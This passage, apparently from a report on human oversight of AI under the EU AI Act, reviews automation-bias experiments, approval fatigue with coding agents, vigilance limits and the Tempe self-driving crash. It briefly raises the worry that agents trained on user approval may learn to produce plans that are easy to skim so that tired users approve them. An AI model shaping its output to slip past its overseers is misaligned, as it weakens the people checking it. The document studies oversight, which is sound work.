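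|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 80 | 120 | 196 | 29% | 6 |
| As in the example | 140 | 60 | 980 | 12.5% | 25 |
| Readily | 180 | 20 | 2,940 | 6% | 97 |

The last column follows from a rule in the same paper. An official should flag a refusal when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong refusal than from a sound one by at least a certain factor. That factor is the ratio of sound to wrong refusals, here 49, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. The official in the example flags a refusal once the factor reaches about two, which fits the rule if a miss is about 25 times as harmful as a false alarm. Any threshold an official uses implies a ratio like this, even if the official has never thought about it.

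Overall accuracy can hide these differences. On a test in which half the refusals are wrong, the officials in the middle and bottom rows would both score 80%. At work, where one refusal in fifty is wrong, the official in the bottom row would miss a third as many errors as the other but raise three times as many false alarms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about the design of AI tools. People may be equally accurate with two tools but demand different amounts of evidence with each, and researchers who measure only accuracy, or agreement with the AI, will not see the difference.

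Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors. The theory does not supply a standard of fairness, so the overseer must choose one before anyone can count hits on these errors. Suppose the software refuses 30% of claims from single parents and 20% of all others. The overseer could not see this difference in any single letter. The difference is unfair if refusal rates should be equal across groups, but may be fair if the software should treat people with the same income alike. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the provider's interpretation of fairness would bind the deployer's overseers. If it did, the official would be checking the software against its maker's idea of a fair result.

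### Capability, feasibility and layers

Gaube and colleagues build on both accounts. They treat monitoring as signal detection and divide it into stages. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A dashboard that shows only claim numbers fails at the first stage. If it shows forty columns of figures, the overseer may not notice the relevant ones.

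Intervening also has preconditions, which they call oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Capability includes the overseers' authority, skills, willingness and grasp of the situation, and how well they coordinate. Coordination covers the case of the two officials who wait for each other. Feasibility depends on whether an action is available and addresses the risk at hand, how much effort and money it requires, and whether it could make matters worse.

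Feasibility covers something the four conditions miss, because Sterz and colleagues count an option as real even when it is unattractive. If the agency's stop button freezes every payment in the country, a capable official has causal power but is unlikely to use it over one doubtful letter. A button that holds a single letter would help, but more training would not.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight of a system into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people review many outputs together, then have the system retrained or redesigned, or change how staff work with it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who finds a problem they cannot fix can pass it to another layer.

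The layers affect each other's results. For example, someone in the systemic layer might discover that 90 of the week's 200 wrong refusals come from one misread type of payslip, and have the fault corrected. The next week, 110 of the 10,000 refusals would be wrong. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the official would catch 77 of them, miss 33 and flag 989 sound refusals. Claimants would be much better off, because misses would have fallen from 60 to 33. But only one flag in fourteen would now be right, so the official's own record would look worse. An agency that judged the official by that record alone would wrongly conclude that its oversight had got worse.

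To help organisations plan oversight, the framework includes a template for describing the task, the overseers, and how the overseers monitor and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. A completed template describes the oversight but does not measure how effective it is, and they list evaluation among the unsolved problems.

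### Capacity, results and documents

Writers on oversight define "effective" differently. Sterz and colleagues treat it as a capacity, which an overseer has even when nothing needs intervention. Gaube and colleagues define it by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and the EDPS similarly asks for a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An inspector who visits an agency will often see neither the capacity nor the results, and will have to rely on documents such as training records and written procedures.

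An official who meets all four conditions has the capacity to oversee the software, but prevents no harm during a month in which it makes no errors. If the provider releases a better version, the agency's results improve even though its overseers are no better. An agency can also hold a certificate for every official and still miss most of the software's errors.

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, so it is mainly about their capacity, which must serve to reduce risk. One missed error is therefore not in itself a breach. However, a long run of missed errors is good evidence that overseers never had the required capacity, and on this reading an agency cannot rebut this evidence just by producing written procedures.

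### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of ways to test compliance, with checklists at one end and experiments at the other. Its sample checklist covers whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to over-trust AI and has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is quick and resembles the audits companies already know. But an organisation can satisfy every item without its overseers detecting anything. The list could also grow indefinitely, for example to cover required skills or the maximum length of a shift.

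The wording of an item can also change the requirement. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into guiding questions for companies. One question is at which stages oversight takes place, which is useful because Article 14 leaves this open. Another is whether the design ensures that a human remains in control of "individual decision-making processes". A company with a human-on-the-loop arrangement might have to answer no, even though Article 14 may well permit that arrangement. Other items only repeat the duty. One method in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, but assessors need a method for making that assessment.

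At the other end of the range, testers have overseers work with the system for a set period and record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. Testers can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining an output. Langer, Lazar and Baum consider this the way to get real evidence, but expensive. It requires people trained in behavioural research, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear whether the organisation must repeat it after each software update or change of staff.

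Testing takes longer when errors are rare. To measure the share of wrong refusals that the hypothetical official catches to within about ten percentage points, a tester needs roughly 80 wrong refusals. If one refusal in fifty is wrong, the official has to check about 4,000 refusals, which takes 667 hours at ten minutes each. A shorter test can easily mislead, because an official who sees only four errors may well catch them all by luck.

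The tester could plant errors, as the Spanish regulator suggests for training and testing. This saves time, but an official who realises that a third of the test cases are wrong will sensibly flag cases more readily than they would at work, so the test will probably overstate the hit rate. The tester can partly correct for this by reporting how well the official distinguishes wrong cases from right ones (sensitivity) separately from how readily they flag cases (the threshold).

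Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist, and an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. This is reasonable because a checklist can show that an overseer lacks causal power, for example when there is no stop button, but an inspector needs to watch people at work to learn whether they understand the system and are still paying attention after four hours. Even then, the cause of a failure is difficult to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred.

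### No figure for "safe enough"

Even with a perfect measurement of effectiveness, the agency could not tell whether it complies. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14(1) as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness, but neither they nor the article specify that level. The Act's rules on risk management require the remaining risk to be acceptable but give no figure. At a seminar in 2025, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg still listed the conditions for sufficiently effective oversight as an open question. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, concludes that effectiveness requires "normative judgment beyond legal mandates".

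Whether oversight counts as effective depends partly on what the result is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people without AI. In their experiment, participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In later blocks they did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it. Whether the same people pass therefore depends on the test and the state of the software, and Article 14 does not specify which test applies.

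The agency must also decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. On the figures in the table above, two officials with the same ability to spot wrong refusals can miss 120 and 20 a week, and each is making the best use of that ability given how serious they consider a miss. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow the agency to weigh false alarms against misses but do not set a ratio. A harmonised standard could set one for a particular use, such as benefits, but its drafters would be making a policy choice that the law left open.

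Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that until somebody makes that choice, small companies may avoid AI because they cannot tell whether they comply, while virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. An organisation can always explain afterwards why its oversight was the best possible. The agency could make such an explanation harder to give by recording, before the software goes live, the hit rate it expects, the false alarms it will tolerate and the standard of fairness it has adopted. Even if an inspector disputed those figures, they could compare them with the officials' later results.

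## Having a person approve every decision

Many organisations assume that human approval is the safest way to comply with a duty of oversight. Approval does have one advantage, which is that refusals wait if the official is ill or distracted, so somebody has a chance to check for a sudden software fault before it affects claimants.

The official therefore has a chance to see every refusal, but can approve one without examining it. Whether approval protects claimants better than a veto depends on how often officials notice and stop wrong refusals.

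### How well people correct a machine's advice

In an early test reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers in the United States to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Each worker read profiles of 25 real defendants whose later behaviour was on record. One group of 250 workers made their estimates unaided, and the other 304 also saw a statistical model's risk score. The accuracy score is 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 1 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

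| | Accuracy score | Compliant defendants wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the risk score improved people's estimates, but people who adjusted the score usually made it less accurate. Only 24% of those who saw the score did better than the score itself. They couldn't tell how accurate it was, and the more confident participants were in their own estimates, the worse they did.

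The task was very hard, even for the model. About 30% of the released defendants in the data broke the terms of their release, so anyone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.79, the same as people who had the model's help. The experiment is better evidence about forecasts that nobody can check when they are made than about benefits cases, where an official can compare the software's income figure with a payslip.

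Participants also used the score differently for black and white defendants. When it was higher than the average unaided estimate, they moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white ones. If the average unaided estimate was 30% and the score was 40%, participants' estimate would rise to about 37% for a black defendant and 35% for a white one. They also chose an estimate above the score more often for black defendants. Green and Chen suspect that participants counted a criminal record twice, once through the score and once from the profile.

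A follow-up by Green and Chen, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the advice. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were unaided, but none got them to rely on the advice more when it was good and less when it was bad.

These participants were lay people, but the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay,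 and the researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

One group chose without help. A second group had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

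The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Unaided, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the discriminatory system, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

Yet they followed neither system closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behavior to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is compatible with the shift against women, because a small but consistent influence over thousands of choices still changes who gets hired. People who reject much of a system's advice may still accept the discriminatory part.

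Money may have contributed, because following either system would have earned most participants more than their own choices did, so anyone who corrected the discrimination risked losing pay. But recruiters face similar pressure at work. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, 13 participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual overseers cannot prevent discrimination by themselves, and that organisations should also monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

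Lay people followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. With neutral advice or none, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor. An agency therefore cannot assume either that its officials will defer to the software or that they will resist it.

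### Where human approvers helped

Some of the best evidence in favour of approvers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about possible child neglect see a score that predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years, then decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's agreement.

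Unlike the online workers who predicted reoffending, these staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the faulty score did not reflect. An official who sees only the software's summary of a claim has no independent information to check it against.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a compatible result in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pools 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with the losses concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

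As the software improves, an agency will therefore find it harder to justify human approval on grounds of accuracy, unless the official has information that the software lacks. But if the law forbids the agency to let software decide alone, the agency has to compare assisted officials with unassisted ones, and in Green and Chen's experiments the assisted people did better.

Most of these studies are short, so they probably overstate how well approvers perform. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) identifies a further problem with trials that show a judge the algorithm's advice in only some cases. People form habits, so a judge who sees advice in half the cases may behave differently from one who sees it in all of them, yet researchers usually assume that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted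 Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designing trials to measure how the algorithm's effect changes as a person makes more decisions with it. Developers of AI agents have begun to collect this kind of data.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Coding agents provide the most data on approval because they ask for it so often. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That could be because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they do object when a request covers a whole piece of work.

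To test whether users notice danger, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

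A human approver would also have added little to the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The testers mostly caught commands that the check would have caught anyway, so requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

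Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. But many real users have stopped reading requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

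Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in.

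Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An experienced user may interrupt often to get better code and still miss a dangerous command.

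In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Actions now go ahead unless the check blocks them, so a typical user has moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems a business runs on.

Mitchell and colleagues think that routine approval gradually makes people worse at oversight, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice people get at the skills they need when it fails. For example, a developer who spends a year approving an agent's code writes less code and gradually gets worse at judging it.

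Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signals of user approval. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may reward agents for producing plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. They have not measured whether this happens.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. One reply is that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow a long plan while the agent carries it out. This explains why the task is harder, but much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill consists of self-reports and early studies. There is better evidence for the decline within a session.

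Their proposed remedies include grouping related actions so that users can judge them together, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, and planting known errors to see whether approvers catch them. They also suggest having people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. That may not be enough, since some of the doctors and medical students in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment recorded correct answers first and then abandoned them.

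### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who co-wrote the risk-score experiments, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), he collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

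1. People worry that a government algorithm is inaccurate, biased or blind to individual circumstances.
2. Policymakers answer the worry by requiring a person to oversee each decision.
3. Most evidence suggests that people cannot reliably correct these faults.
4. So the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe, and shifts the blame for its errors to the person who uses it.

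A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can shift to the people who use an AI system. Police arrested a black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers who used it, and the chief called the investigative work "sloppy". Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, because they chose to put such a tool into use.

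Green also criticises a 2016 judgment in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. He argues that the court has no reason to allow the score if it may not change any sentence, and that if it may, a judge's discretion has not removed the court's worries about its accuracy. His argument goes a little too far, because a score can reasonably affect the sentence in a close case without determining sentences in other cases. But a judge using it that way needs to know how much weight it deserves, and Green and Chen's participants were bad at judging this.

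The third premise is the most open to dispute. It is well supported for predictions about future behaviour, but weaker where the approver has independent information, as in Allegheny County, where Green acknowledges that staff corrected many errors. The second premise only partly describes the AI Act, which requires oversight in addition to duties on data, accuracy and risk management. Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism applies most directly to approving each decision, and much less to reviewing patterns or setting limits.

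He would replace blanket oversight rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This would slow agencies down, and public approval doesn't guarantee good statistics. The demand for evidence is easier to defend. An agency that wants to rely on forty approvers could first give them a few hundred test claims with known errors and publish how many of the errors they caught.

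### What the law can demand about automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 for making only the provider responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect how much people over-rely on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore interpret the agency's duty to assign competent, trained and supported overseers as covering their awareness of the bias, as far as the agency controls its causes.

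They also expect some providers to treat the duty as one of notification and simply add a warning to the manual. They think this is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and the evidence supports them. Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that one system could lead them to discriminate, and participants followed it as readily as the fair one. That warning concerned the system's bias rather than the participants' own, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and direct instructions to check the machine.

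Inattention is difficult to prove, because one wrong approval could have many causes. An expert would need to examine a series of decisions, and could check their time stamps for signs that officials weren't paying attention. If the agency's records show that officials approved a refusal every 14 seconds, even when the medical file was thirty pages long, expert evidence about what they were thinking would be unnecessary.

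Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The duty would then keep up with the science and cover other biases too. Covering other biases matters because a measure against over-reliance can push people into rejecting sound advice, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were already reluctant to follow any advice. However, providers would face uncertainty because they would have to work out what divided research implies for a particular product. A standard could reduce this uncertainty by setting requirements that an inspector can check, such as a maximum number of cases per shift and regular tests with planted errors.

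The Act also has a gap where automation bias matters most. Article 14 does not apply if a provider concludes under Article 6(3) that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. But if officials routinely change their assessment to match the software's output, the software has far more influence on the result than the exemption is meant to allow. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to assess the risk of automation bias before they claim the exemption.

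### The volumes and stakes that suit approval

An approver has a clear advantage on one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, causal power, because no decision takes effect without their approval. Whether they meet the other three depends on the job. Epistemic access requires time to study the file and, preferably, information that the software did not supply. Repetitive requests weaken self-control, and approvers may lose fitting intentions when withholding approval makes the queue longer.

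The number of decisions therefore matters a great deal. At ten minutes a file, one official can properly review 48 refusals in an eight-hour day. If four officials have one day to handle 2,000 refusals, they can either approve them all at just under a minute each or review 192 properly and let the software send the rest unreviewed.

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 are wrong, and officials catch 15% of errors when rushed and 70% when they have time. Rushed officials who review all 2,000 catch six errors. Officials who carefully read 192 refusals picked at random catch only about three, because the sample contains about four errors. To catch more than six, they would need 192 files containing at least nine of the 40 errors, more than twice as many as a random sample would contain. Rushed review of every case can therefore catch more errors than careful review of a few, so an agency that replaces it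 needs a good way of finding doubtful cases.

The calculation changes if some errors are much worse than others. An agency could require approval only for refusals that would leave a claimant without money for rent, or that depend on a medical judgement, and spend the full ten minutes on each. For these cases approval is better than a veto, because an official who falls behind delays the decision instead of letting a harmful one through. The case for approval is even clearer for decisions to remove a child from home, which are few, hard to undo and dependent on facts that a visiting social worker may know but that may be missing from the software's data. In an emergency, however, waiting for approval could endanger the child.

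Waiting can also harm people in ordinary benefits cases. If officials must approve grants as well as refusals, people who qualify will wait longer for money they need. The agency could let the software make grants without approval and require it only for refusals, but some payments would then be made by mistake.

With AI agents, the same reasoning supports requiring approval for whole plans and for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times, which a person can manage without approving by reflex. But those eight actions must be identified in advance, and Anthropic's study used an AI model to classify actions. If such a model misclassifies an irreversible action as harmless,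 the agent will take it without asking the user.

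## Monitoring in real time with the power to stop

In the classic on-the-loop arrangement, an AI system can act without anyone's approval, but a person watching may be able to stop the action. That person could be an official at a dashboard, an engineer in a control room or a safety driver behind the wheel of a self-driving car. They can prevent harm only if they can notice a problem and respond in time.

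### The timing condition

Real-time monitoring can prevent harm from an output only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the output takes effect

Both sides are measured from when the system produces the output. If people can fully undo the effect for a while, the deadline is when they no longer can. The time to detect includes any delay before an alert appears, and the time to act includes the machine's response time. For example, a car braking as hard as it can from 44 miles an hour takes about two seconds to stop.

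Suppose an output takes effect after 10 seconds. An alert appears after 2 seconds, and the person on duty needs 5 more to understand it, decide and press the button. They finish at 7 seconds, with 3 to spare. If two outputs trigger alerts at the same moment, the same person finishes with the first at 7 seconds and the second at 12, which is 2 seconds too late.

Overlaps like this are common even when the work looks light. If these alerts arrive at random, once a minute on average, and one person handles them in order, about 4% of the responses come too late. At six alerts a minute, about a third come too late, although the person is busy only half the time. A test that presents one alert at a time would not reveal these late responses. The EU's trading rules require alerts within five seconds, which limits only part of the sum. The draft European standard's clause on reaction time might eventually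 cover more of it.

An organisation can also meet the condition by delaying when outputs take effect. Baum and Laux count a review before that point as real-time oversight "with latency", because the person can still change the individual output. By this standard, an official who reads Monday's refusals on Tuesday morning, before the post goes out, is monitoring in real time. Watching live does not meet the condition if the person has only half a second to react.

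A hold gives the official more time to stop each letter but doesn't add working hours. One official can still properly read only 48 of the 2,000 refusals in a day, so the hold helps only if something directs the official to the refusals that most need checking.

An output can also take effect in stages. If a mistaken refusal letter arrives on Monday and the next payment is due on Friday, an official who corrects the decision on Thursday prevents a missed payment but not three days of worry. An agency that claims to meet the timing condition should specify which effects it means to prevent.

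### How long people can watch

The time to detect is the hardest part to guarantee, because people struggle to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the British air force during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals from submarines. His paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours, and pressed a key whenever they saw it jump two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

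Researchers still dispute how much of this decline is a loss of sensitivity and how much is a change of threshold, in which people learn that signals are rare and become more reluctant to report one. An organisation could probably correct a change of threshold by planting test errors, so that people expect to find something. A loss of sensitivity calls for breaks and shorter shifts.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a screen on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge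 only whether the results look acceptable. Baum and Laux conclude that moving someone from approving decisions to monitoring them may make effective oversight harder, because the monitor has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part.

People are worse at catching a machine's mistakes when the machine is consistently reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. Participants caught about a third of the engine faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four in five when its reliability varied. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the faults, so an official with other duties is likely to do worse than one who only monitors.

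Experiments on automated driving measure how long people take to respond once something has caught their attention. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower if they had a device in their hands or were looking at something other than the road, and faster if the car used a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal.

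People take longer when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when they were ready, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

An organisation that sets a deadline should therefore look at its slowest responses rather than the average. If five seconds is enough nine times out of ten, the tenth output still takes effect before anyone can stop it. Driving is also an easy case in one respect, because most adults already know how to drive and can see the hazard through the windscreen. An official who has to open a file and compare a payslip with the software's figure will take much longer.

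### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign fault, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

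| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| About 2 | The last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
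| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. An alert could not have given Vasquez that much time. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car needed about two seconds to stop, so even if the alarm had sounded immediately, braking could at most have made the impact less severe. Only somebody already watching the road could have met the timing condition.

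Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking for a second because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and they relied on the operator as the main safeguard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

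Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named this failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crossing and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of a machine, typically because it seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

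When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before testing on public roads.

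Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 but declined to charge Uber. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence said Vasquez had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. It also said a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put a single employee in the car.

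*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in that position. According to the NTSB's figures, an attentive operator did not have to respond instantly. It is harder to say whether Uber could reasonably expect an operator to stay attentive, shift after shift, in a car that almost always drove itself correctly.

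Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Vasquez had causal power until about two seconds before the impact, because she could brake or steer. She would have had epistemic access if she had been looking at the road, since the NTSB found nothing that blocked the view. She lacked either self-control or fitting intentions, and which one she lacked affects how much of the blame is hers. The prosecution treated the distraction as a failure to do her job, whereas the NTSB called it a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because streaming a programme is a choice, but a company that gives many people such a monotonous task can predict that some of them will do it.

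### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the behaviour of a machine that the operator barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public attention settled on the operators and pilots even though the systems' design had contributed.

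The Tempe crash fits this description only in part, because Vasquez had time to act. The soldier with half a second to veto a C-RAM gun is a clearer case. But the term applies well to how responsibility was divided in Arizona, where the only criminal case was against the person with the least influence over the car's design, the crew's size and the supervision of operators.

*Don't blame me*, the drone experiment of 2026, tested how much control people need before they feel responsible. Each of the 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that flew by itself until a sound announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. They then watched for ten seconds and had up to seven more to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct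 action was always available in the first nine rounds, but every action in the tenth led to a crash.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. Two options were enough to restore the feeling, and four or six made no significant further difference. The people who felt less responsible didn't hold the drone's developer any more responsible, so some of the responsibility was assigned to no one.

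Participants with one option also decided faster and chose correctly more often, but narrowing the choice to four or two options improved neither speed nor accuracy. A designer who wants faster decisions may therefore be tempted to remove the choice altogether. The person would then serve only to take the blame, and *Don't blame me* questions whether the law should still require a person in that role.

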